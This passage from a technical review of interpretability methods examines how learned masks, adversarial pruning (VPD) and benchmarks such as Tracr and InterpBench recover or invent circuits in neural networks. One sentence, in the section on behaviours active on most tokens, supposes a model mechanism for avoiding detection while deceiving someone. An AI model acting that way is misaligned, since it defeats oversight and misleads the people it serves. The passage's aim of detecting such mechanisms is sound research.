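Causal scrubbing can accept a wrong explanation. For example, an explanation of IOI might treat the heads that lower the correct name's score as irrelevant. The test would then replace those heads' activations with random ones, which reduces their negative effect and can make the explanation look more complete than it is. Redwood Research suggests adding an adversary that would make the explanation more specific wherever this changes the result most. VPD's adversary chooses ablations instead of editing an explanation, but both are meant to expose omitted parts that counteract each other.

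### Masks that make random networks work

Earlier work on image classifiers had shown how much accuracy a mask can add to an untrained network. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask over those weights. Without a mask, such a network performs at chance, which is about 10% accuracy on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the accuracy these networks reached with the best masks.

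| Network | Mask on random weights | Same, with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Rescaling multiplies the weights the mask keeps in a layer by the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept. If the mask keeps a quarter of the weights, they become four times as large. In the deepest network, rescaling closed most of the gap to ordinary training.

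Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. Setting a weight to zero changes it, and a well-chosen mask moves many weights in the direction ordinary training would have moved them. A network can therefore learn something new through mask optimization, even when the optimizer can only delete weights.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Its algorithm scores each weight, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer up to a fixed percentage, and adjusts the scores with a straight-through estimator. In a large random network (Wide ResNet-50), it found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and equally accurate.

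They explain the result with a counting argument. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of working well, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none of them works is about

(1 − q)^S.

With q at one in a million and S at ten million, this is about 0.00005. The formula gives an intuition rather than a proof, because it treats the subnetworks as independent although they share weights. But S grows extremely fast with the width of the network, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks contained better subnetworks.

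One objection is that the results on random networks are merely an instance of the lottery ticket hypothesis and have no bearing on interpretability. According to this objection, a large enough search will eventually find a random subnetwork that performs a task, but we can still learn what a trained component is for from its structure. However, the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that are trained after they are selected. The experiments on random networks never changed the weights, so the search had to find a subnetwork that already worked, which is harder.

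The reply corrects the comparison but answers only part of the objection. A mask's success on random weights doesn't prove that circuits in trained networks are invented, but it does mean that high accuracy alone doesn't prove the mechanism existed before the search. The risk that the search built the mechanism also depends on how many components the mask can choose from. Even the digit classifier had 266,000 weights, whereas a mask over the attention heads of GPT-2 small has only 144 heads to choose from and probably much less room to build something new. Masks over single neurons and coordinates lie in between.

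### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the work of Gao and colleagues with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third task, choosing a question mark or a full stop to end a sentence, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

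The replication pruned with zero ablation, which usually gave much smaller circuits than the original work's mean ablation. The failures described below therefore don't show how often mean ablation would fail. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

In the pronoun task, the model completes prompts such as "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she". For the control, the researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A model trained on stories should not have learned this nonsense task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 (more than 95% accuracy). The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

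The model needs to know the gender of a name to choose a pronoun, so the mask probably built this circuit by reusing that information and connecting it to two new words. The connection to those words is still an artefact. Someone who didn't know that the task was nonsense might report that the model has a mechanism for turning a male name into "is".

The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that real mechanisms take fewer nodes. But it would be hard to turn this into a threshold, because real behaviours differ in complexity, and a 30-node circuit for an unfamiliar behaviour could be genuine or an artefact. It would be better to build a nonsense version of each task from the same prompts and report both circuit sizes.

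Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found much the same in a vision transformer, which classifies images. Masks trained to send images of one class to the output for an unrelated class reached 92.9% accuracy on new images while keeping 19.0% of the nodes. With randomly assigned labels, which leave no rule to learn, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%. Masks can thus connect a distinction the network already makes to an output that doesn't normally depend on it.

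### Nodes that change their roles

Nonsense tasks reveal invented behaviour, but a circuit for a real task can also work differently from the network. In the replication, one pronoun circuit kept nodes in a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit kept none of the head's query or key nodes, which determine where it attends, so the head attended evenly to all the tokens.

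The circuit still gave the right answers because of which value nodes it kept. A head's output is a weighted sum of the values at each token, and the remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Averaging over the whole prompt therefore passed on little except the name. The intact head also carries other values, so it has to select the right token. Someone studying only the circuit would miss this selection step, which is central to how the intact model finds the name.

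Other nodes carried different information after pruning. Two of the examples below come from a simplified version of IOI in which the answer is "him" or "her", and the third comes from the punctuation task.

| Node | Activity in the pruned model | Activity in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer node, simplified IOI | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, simplified IOI | At the last token, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the last token, unrelated to the first name |
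| MLP output, punctuation | Negative on questions, close to zero elsewhere | At the last token, doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

These changes can happen because ablation alters the inputs to the remaining nodes. The first example is the least serious, because the node is more active for male names than for female ones in both versions, and the change may be only a shift in its baseline. The other two nodes supply the answer in the circuit but carry no corresponding information at the last token of the intact model. Their labels would therefore be wrong for the network the researcher wanted to explain.

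Recording each node's activity in both models on the same prompts is an easy way to check for this problem. If the activity differs, the simplest reading of the circuit is ruled out, although matching activity doesn't establish that the intact network uses the node.

### A rule the network does not follow

The simplified IOI task also allowed a test of generalization. A prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first person. The masks were trained only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders, and two rules give the right answer on all of these:

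| Names in the prompt | Right answer | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: choose the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |

The larger of the two models tested answered 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts correctly. A model that relied on rule 2 would get nearly all the same-gender prompts wrong, so this one must mainly use the first name.

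The researcher then ran the search 100 times with different starting values and orders of the training data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, so it passed the usual test on the training prompts. But many of these circuits had the wrong rule. On same-gender prompts, they gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0, as rule 2 predicts.

The choice of prompts is partly responsible, because a loss computed only on opposite-gender prompts can't distinguish the two rules. The intact model may also contain a weak version of rule 2, which could explain some of its drop from 89% to 81%. In that case, the search found a real but minor mechanism and left out the main one. The results show that the circuit can be a poor guide to the network's behaviour on new prompts, but they don't prove that rule 2 is an artefact of the mask.

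### How layer normalization amplifies a weak signal

Part of the explanation for such small circuits may lie in layer normalization, whose rescaling can strengthen the signals that remain after ablation. In the variant that Gao and colleagues' models use, it divides the residual stream by

s = √(average of the squared coordinates).

Suppose that in the intact model s is 10, and 20 nodes each add 0.1 to the evidence for "he". Together they add 2, which becomes 0.2 after normalization. Now suppose a circuit keeps only one of these nodes, and removing the rest of the network reduces s to 0.5. The remaining node still adds 0.1, but this also becomes 0.2 after normalization, which equals the contribution of all 20 nodes in the intact model.

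This resembles the rescaling that made masks on random networks more accurate, except that the network does it automatically. It may also help the pronoun circuit whose attention is evenly spread. In a six-token prompt, the name receives only a sixth of the head's attention, but later normalization can make up for the weaker signal.

In the replication, the residual stream just before the final normalization was indeed smaller in the pruned models. To prevent amplification, the researcher ran the intact model first, saved every value of s, and used the saved values in the pruned model. In the example above, the remaining node would then contribute 0.1/10 = 0.01. With the scales frozen, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

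With the scales frozen, more of the simplified IOI circuits generalized to same-gender prompts in the larger model, but fewer did in the smaller one. The pruning settings may account for some of this difference. The researcher tuned them once for each model and task, so one lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs. Still, a circuit can follow the wrong rule without amplification, so freezing the scales is at best a partial remedy. Bushnaq proposed the adversarial recipe for ordinary circuits in response to these results.

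### A revised protocol for vision transformers

Zhang designed a masking protocol for vision transformers with these failures in mind, to test whether removing weights from a trained model makes its decisions simpler. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang trained a mask over 74,160 nodes to select a small set that reproduces the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to that class. The protocol makes three changes to ordinary mask training.

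The mask learns to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, because training on labels rewards a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes. In a model with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on labels separated their class from others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself.

Second, the protocol limits amplification by layer normalization. When Zhang froze the scales in circuits that had been trained on labels without this limit, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the original model and by 11.3 points in the model with 90% of its weights removed. Training masks with frozen scales caused a different problem. Mean ablation can make some activations much larger than usual, and dividing them by the original, smaller scale then produces numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. The protocol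 therefore divides by

max(s_intact, s_masked),

the larger of the scales in the intact and the masked model. This prevents a weak signal from being amplified but still allows unusually large activations to be scaled down.

Third, Zhang compares circuits only after trimming them to the same level of agreement with their models. The measure is Cohen's κ,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

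The correction matters when a model rarely predicts a class, because a circuit that never predicts that class would still agree with the model most of the time.

Under this protocol, circuits in the original model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and circuits in the main pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. A separate comparison on 20 classes used a model with 90% of its weights removed. That model's circuits were 0.29 points larger than the original model's with the limit on amplification, but 2.32 points smaller when Zhang evaluated the same masks without it. The treatment of layer normalization therefore reversed the apparent direction of the difference, although neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

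The replication shows that a learned mask can produce spurious circuits in sparse models, which is a reason to measure the sixteenfold difference reported by Gao and colleagues again with a stricter pruning method. It doesn't show that sparse training fails to make networks simpler. Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse and dense models in the same way, so a better method might enlarge both sets of circuits and could make the ratio larger or smaller. Zhang's results don't settle this, because those models were made sparse after ordinary training, whereas Gao and colleagues' models were trained under a sparsity constraint.

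Zhang also tested the circuits in a way that their training had not rewarded. After removing 70% of the original model's weights without retraining, Zhang restored some of the removed weights for one class at a time. Restoring weights inside the class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, measured by the log-probability of the correct answer. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. In a stricter comparison that also matched the weights by layer and estimated importance, the figures were 94% and 8%.

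These circuits evidently contain many of the weights that each class depends on. But the test doesn't show how the nodes work together, and a set containing 15% of the network is far from a readable mechanism. The protocol also still ablates the whole complement at once, so it can miss nodes that cancel each other out.

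## The same behaviour pruned with and without an adversary

Like most mask training, Zhang's protocol scores a circuit only with everything outside it ablated at once. To find out what an adversary adds, Bushnaq and colleagues pruned their decomposed language model for the same predictions with and without one. The circuits found with an adversary were 11 to 27 times as large as those found without one. The smaller circuits gave the right answer under ordinary masks but failed when an adversary chose the ablations. However, the comparison covers only three prompts, and the two procedures also differed in ways other than the adversary.

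### The decomposed model

At the end of VPD's training, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 of them (2.1%) had a causal importance above zero. The second of the four layers had only 848 live subcomponents and used about 19 per position, while the last had 3,472 and used 92.

The number of live subcomponents doesn't seem to depend much on how many the researcher provides. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, by a different count that includes every subcomponent that activates at least once per million tokens.

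Keeping only the subcomponents with causal importance above zero raised the intact model's average loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.94 nats per token. The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its original training. Using the causal importances themselves as masks gave 2.99, and random masks gave 2.84. Random masks leave more of the network in place, and VPD trains on them but never on the causal importances alone.

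Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately left this score out of the training loss. They say that adding it would make it trivial to get an almost perfect score with the causal importances as masks, but that the decomposition would not then capture more of the model's computation. Ordinary mask training optimizes this kind of score.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The first prompt is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Each circuit came from the single-prompt optimization described earlier, which keeps "her" likely with as few subcomponents as possible. The procedures used different masks:

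- Ordinary pruning used the causal importances as masks, so whatever the circuit omitted was fully ablated.
- Stochastic pruning ablated the omitted subcomponents by random amounts.
- Adversarial pruning combined random masks with masks chosen by an adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the finished circuits with different kinds of masks. They repeated this with "The prince lost his crown", where the intact model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun, with a dash where they report no figure.

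| Prompt | Pruning | Subcomponents kept | Ordinary masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess | Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Princess | Stochastic | 14 | – | – | Below 0.0005 |
| Princess | Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince | Ordinary | 6 | – | – | – |
| Prince | Adversarial | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The small "prince" circuit also predicts "his" under ordinary masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as not adversarially robust at all.

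Testing the six-subcomponent "princess" circuit in the usual way, with ordinary masks, would not reveal a problem with it, even on a new prompt. Under those masks, the circuit gives the right answer with more confidence than the intact model. On "The lady lost her crown", which was not used in its training, it gives "her" a probability of 0.895 under ordinary masks but only 0.275 under random ones.

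Random masks don't expose the problem on the original prompt either, where the circuit scores 0.969 under them. Training with random masks doesn't prevent the problem, since the 14-subcomponent circuit trained that way also collapses under the adversary. The damage comes from particular combinations of ablations that random sampling is unlikely to produce.

### What the small circuit leaves out

The six subcomponents form two pathways, which correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways in the 150-subcomponent circuit. Four of them carry information from "princess" to "lost" through the MLP in the first layer and the attention in the last. The other two are in the third layer's MLP, where they respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

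Ordinary pruning found a real part of the mechanism, since at least one of the six subcomponents also matters in the intact model. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the attention output subcomponent at the end of the first pathway, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the circuit pruned without an adversary missed whatever suppresses the pathways that favour other words. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes such a pathway and its suppressor together, like the cancelling pairs described earlier. An adversary can leave the pathway on and ablate its suppressor, so a circuit that has to withstand this must include the suppressor.

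The small circuit also leaves out the step that finds the noun. In the larger circuit, query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token direct the last layer's attention from "lost" to the word before it. None of the small circuit's six subcomponents is a query or key subcomponent. With all query and key subcomponents ablated, every attention score should be zero, so each head should spread its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". A third of the attention still reaches "princess", which is evidently enough when there is no competing signal. The pronoun circuit in the replication of Gao and colleagues' work had the same fault.

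Of the 150 subcomponents in the larger "princess" circuit, 95 appear at the same positions in the larger "prince" circuit, including those that respond to the verb but not those that carry the female signal. In the small "prince" circuit, the corresponding four subcomponents respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

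They support this by running the "princess" prompt with only the six "prince" subcomponents, which gives "his". But that circuit lacks the pathway that carries the female signal, so its failure to predict "her" is weak evidence about the intact model. The removal experiment is better evidence for a male default, because the rest of the model was still in place when its output changed to "his".

### A closing bracket

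On the third prompt, "< u , v", the intact model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Ordinary pruning kept 14 subcomponents and adversarial pruning kept 158. The 14-subcomponent circuit again gave the right answer under ordinary masks and failed completely under adversarial ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 3. The main route through the small circuit goes from the opening bracket through the MLP in layer 0 and the attention in layer 2, then through the MLPs in layers 2 and 3. The large circuit also uses the attention in layer 1, where five output subcomponents bring information about the bracket to "v". Some of this information seems to help the attention in layer 2 attend to an opening bracket, so the two attention layers work partly in sequence.

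Removing the layer 1 attention outputs provides a test that doesn't depend on the adversary alone:

| Network | Probability of ">" after removal |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.015 |
| 158-subcomponent circuit, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| 158-subcomponent circuit, ordinary masks | About 1.000 |

The intact model needs these outputs, since its probability was 0.547 before their removal. Testing with ordinary masks would make them look unnecessary, even though this circuit was found with an adversary. The misleading result therefore comes from how the circuit is tested as well as how it is found.

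This is the best evidence in the comparison, because we can use the intact model to tell which test is right. But adversarial masks tend to lower scores, so a low score after a removal is less surprising than a high one. It would help to know whether the score under these masks also stays about the same after removing a part that matters little in the intact model. Two of layer 3's three attention output subcomponents are candidates, since removing both lowers the intact model's probability only slightly, from 0.547 to 0.498.

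Removing the third one, by contrast, essentially destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this is because it sets the typical size of activations, not because it carries information about brackets. An adversarial circuit can thus include parts that the model needs for almost any prediction, so the circuit's size doesn't measure the size of the mechanism specific to the behaviour.

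Other removals show that the small circuit also contains important components. The two circuits share two MLP subcomponents, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3. Removing the layer 2 subcomponent from the intact model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.243, removing the layer 3 subcomponent reduced it to 0.158, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so these two subcomponents seem to help identify which kind of bracket is open.

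The drawback of the larger circuit is that nobody has fully explained it. Bushnaq and colleagues traced parts of each large circuit by hand and say their accounts are far from complete. The small circuits helped by showing which main pathways to start with.

### Differences other than the adversary

Some of the difference in size comes from the penalty on causal importance, which had a coefficient of 1.0 for the six-subcomponent "princess" circuit and 0.09 for the 150-subcomponent one. For "prince", the coefficients were 1.0 and 0.05. A penalty 11 or 20 times as heavy would produce a smaller circuit even if nothing else changed.

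The bracket circuits are easier to compare, with coefficients of 0.1 for ordinary pruning and 0.05 for adversarial pruning. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran adversarial pruning with a coefficient of 0.1 for a related prediction, the model's weaker tendency to close the bracket straight after "u". That circuit had 162 subcomponents, compared with 14 for ordinary pruning with the same coefficient. The predictions aren't identical, but the penalty is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

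A second difficulty is that excess confidence doesn't distinguish pruning with an adversary from pruning without one. Bushnaq and colleagues note that circuits pruned without an adversary often score much better than the intact model, and they take this as further confirmation that such circuits are unfaithful. But under ordinary masks, the 150-subcomponent circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000, further from the intact model's 0.586 than the small circuit's 0.895.

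Both methods were trained on the label with the loss −log p("her"), which keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, whatever the intact model predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe using the KL divergence at the chosen position instead, which would penalise a circuit for being too confident.

The label also limits what the adversary can reveal. The adversary is rewarded only for making "her" less likely, and optimization generally doesn't favour keeping subcomponents that work against "her". These subcomponents are part of the reason the intact model reaches only 0.586, yet a circuit could withstand every possible attack without including them.

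Bushnaq and colleagues also used the same adversary for training and evaluation. They trained the large "princess" circuit against four steps of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, and they attacked the small circuit with the same settings. Only the large circuit was trained against this attack, so its better performance is unsurprising. The size of the gap is more informative. Under attack, the probability of "her" was more than 880 times as high in the large circuit as in the small one.

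A stronger attack might still break the large circuit. With a learning rate of 1, a source can cross its whole range in about one step, so a four-step search is coarse. The complete decomposition withstood long searches much less well than short ones. Its KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

Part of the small circuit's collapse could also come from harmless interference, which an adversary can exploit more easily when it attacks a single prompt. At 205 subcomponents per position, a three-token prompt would have about 600 live ones, so the adversary would control almost all of them when attacking the small circuit and about 450 when attacking the large one. A useful control would be to add 144 randomly chosen live subcomponents to the six and repeat the attack. If "her" still became improbable, it would have to matter which 144 subcomponents the large circuit adds, not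 just how many.

One result for the complete decomposition doesn't depend on an attack. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition without the adversarial loss and compared the two at different values of the source r. The one trained with an adversary predicted text much better when r was small, meaning the unimportant subcomponents were almost completely off. Training against an adversary therefore improved more than resistance to that adversary. This benefit may not carry over to pruning, where the subcomponents stay fixed.

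### Editing the model by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model's computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't just change how the model responds to a colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. For one of these, they replaced the output vector U_c with a vector that promotes the letter "o":

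W′ = W − (U_c + α u_o/‖u_o‖) V_cᵀ.

Here u_o is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because V_c · x is negative for emoticons in this subcomponent, so the edited matrix adds a positive amount of u_o. The edit required no training and made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon.

To measure the side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edited model's predictions with the original model's on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, and on tokens throughout the dataset where the subcomponent was unimportant. They also trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change. Adapters trained on 10 examples did less damage than the hand edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples did less damage in both places.

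The hand edit is therefore not the best way to change this behaviour when there is enough training data. Bushnaq and colleagues also call the example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after seeing that the model had subcomponents devoted to them. Goodfire, the company behind VPD, is less cautious in its *Paper Summary*, which says that such precise edits demonstrate that the method "identifies real computational machinery".

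The edit is partly independent evidence, because it changes the full model and is evaluated without an adversary. But it tests only half of the subcomponent. Overwriting U_c discarded what the subcomponent originally contributed and kept only V_c, which detects emoticons. The result shows that V_c is a good detector, but a direction that tracked emoticons without helping the original model complete them would have worked just as well.

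A better test would keep both vectors and change only their strength. One of VPD's developers later did this by training a single multiplier for a layer 3 attention subcomponent that responds to German text. Training on about four German tokens raised the loss on German to the level of random guessing and the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats. LoRAs on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens for a similar result.

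The edit also left French and Spanish almost untouched, although the training objective protected only English. LoRAs often damaged both languages, even when confined to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent, so the choice of matrix can't explain the edit's precision. The edit did damage Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent isn't purely German.

This comparison favours the subcomponent in two ways. The decomposition had already learned from German text, which isn't included in the count of four tokens. The developer also chose this subcomponent after an edit to 16 subcomponents had damaged other languages. The two editing experiments support the claim that some subcomponents are useful units, but they don't show that the adversary made them useful, because neither included a decomposition trained without one.

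### Do other circuit studies have the same problem?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a large fraction of the circuit literature probably shares this fault. They reason that other methods use the learned mask itself as the ablation, so their circuits are very unlikely to withstand adversarial ablation, and that circuits that can't withstand it are unlikely to be mechanistically faithful.

They infer this from how the other methods work and from their own three prompts, and didn't run an adversary against a circuit from another study. The first step is still plausible, because ordinary mask training doesn't reward robustness to partial ablation, and Hadad and colleagues found that many ordinary circuits in vision models failed much milder tests.

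The second step is harder to accept as it stands. VPD's own decomposition fails under a long enough adversarial search, so its circuits would also count as unfaithful if any successful attack were proof of unfaithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness and haven't settled how much is enough. Without a threshold, we can't use attack results to sort the circuits in the literature into faithful and unfaithful ones.

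Their examples may also be unusually vulnerable because each small circuit was optimized for one word on one prompt. Most other studies look for a mask that works on many prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, trained their circuit for indirect object identification on 200 prompts. Such a circuit is less able to depend on the peculiarities of one sentence, but it can still omit components that cancel each other in every sentence.

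Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked individual neurons by their estimated effect instead of training a mask. With mean ablation, keeping only about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them almost eliminated it. Bushnaq and colleagues report the first kind of test for the six "princess" subcomponents, but they don't describe removing all six together.

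Arora and colleagues also changed neurons while the rest of the model ran normally. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" they varied the activation of one neuron that seemed to promote capitals. For most questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

Neither test searches for damaging combinations among the neurons that these circuits leave out, so an adversary might still find some. That would refute a claim that the circuit contains everything the model uses, but not the narrower claim that the selected neurons strongly influence the answer. So how much of the literature is called into question depends on which claim each study makes, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't separate the two.

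Their closest test of other methods is a comparison with transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLP blocks. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the language model's loss rose. Some transcoders were trained on the intact model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table compares the transcoders with VPD keeping every subcomponent whose causal importance is above zero.

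| Method | Increase in loss, same conditions as in training | Increase in loss, other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on intact activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 |

VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions and when only one MLP block was replaced at a time. The best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but much worse under others. They had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors as well as to imitate the MLP blocks. Transcoders aren't masks, so this doesn't confirm the claim about circuit studies, but it shows, without an adversary, the same kind of failure in another family of methods.

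### Behaviours that are active on most tokens

In an online discussion of VPD, one reader asked whether the method depends on each component being needed for only a few tokens. The most important mechanisms might not meet this condition. For example, a mechanism for avoiding detection while deceiving someone might be needed for one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but much more often after further training if it drove dangerous behaviour.

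One of the developers replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are active almost everywhere. For example, one attention head in layer 1 gives most of its attention, on average, to the previous token, and many other heads give that token a substantial share. In layer 1, where this behaviour is spread over several heads, Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of it to one query subcomponent, important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent, important on 99.8%. This was the only query subcomponent in the layer whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

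The developer conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position. In theory, the training loss still favours separating them unless they are always active together, but a simple calculation shows that the advantage becomes very small.

Suppose one matrix contains two rank-one circuits, each needed independently on a fraction f of tokens. A correct decomposition gives each circuit its own subcomponent, so a token needs 2f subcomponents on average. A mixed decomposition uses two subcomponents that each contain part of both circuits. Both subcomponents are needed whenever either circuit is, so the average is 2(1 − (1 − f)²).

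| Tokens that need each circuit | Correct decomposition | Mixed decomposition | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0398 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 1% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The calculation leaves out the frequency penalty, but that penalty can't separate circuits that are always active together either. Experiments would have to show whether training can pick up a saving of 1%, and the developer wasn't sure the current method could do so under realistic conditions.

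The previous-token example doesn't answer this, because the query and key subcomponents belong to different matrices. VPD decomposes each matrix separately, so it never had to separate the two subcomponents.

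## Tests on models whose mechanisms are known

Nobody has an independent description of how a language model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", so a researcher with two different circuits for that prediction can't check either against a known mechanism. One way to get a known mechanism is to build the network, either by compiling a program into its weights or by training it to follow a circuit chosen in advance.

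### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformers. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

One program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages these marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

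1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers so that every part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

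In the compiled model, one MLP block marks the "x" tokens and one attention head does the averaging. The architecture requires attention and MLP layers in a fixed order, so the model also has an attention layer and an MLP block that do nothing. A correct circuit leaves out these two layers.

Such a model can show that a method fails. If a search can't find one head and one MLP block in a network that contains almost nothing else, there is little reason to trust it on GPT-2. Success is weaker evidence, and Lindner and colleagues call these tests a minimum bar. Most of the model's weights are zero, no two variables share a dimension, and there is no layer normalization, so the model lacks the interference and amplification that can mislead a mask in an ordinary network.

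Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They penalised differences from the original model in every layer's output and in the final answer. A compressed model for sorting numbers still reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly and could not serve as an answer key.

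### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made known mechanisms part of the training objective for *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 small transformers. They trained 85 of the models to follow compiled programs and one to follow a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

The training uses interchange interventions, another name for resampling a chosen component. It resamples a node in the network, makes the corresponding swap in the intended circuit, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. This trains each node in the circuit to carry its assigned variable.

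This leaves the other nodes unconstrained. Suppose the intended circuit computes 3x + 2 in a single node, A, and two other nodes add x and −x to the output. These two terms cancel, so swapping A always has the intended effect, even though each of the other nodes affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps a node outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. Swapping the node that adds x changes the output, so it incurs a penalty.

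The 16 models in the main evaluation were trained until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all validation examples. Their weights also look much more like an ordinary network's than a compiled model's do. For one task, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the benchmark model and an ordinarily trained model was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the compiled model and the ordinarily trained one.

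However, the known circuits are only as reliable as the interventions used in training. Nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect when Gupta and colleagues resampled them or replaced them with their averages, but some had large effects when set to zero. In one task, zeroing the median node outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

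Ablating all the outside nodes together caused errors even when they were replaced with their averages. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks in the main evaluation ranged from 63% to 100%. The strictness loss had swapped only one outside node at a time, so training never required the network to stay accurate when all of them were ablated. For 69 later models, the program swapped a random half of the outside nodes at once. This discourages backup nodes, but it still tests random combinations rather than the most damaging ones.

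These networks are also very small, and each performs a single task, whereas a language model runs many mechanisms at once. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their benchmark will not give faithful results on large models either. That may be too strong for methods that rely on gradients. The benchmark's models had unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, so such a method could fail on the benchmark for a reason that doesn't apply to other models.

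### How well trained masks recover the circuit

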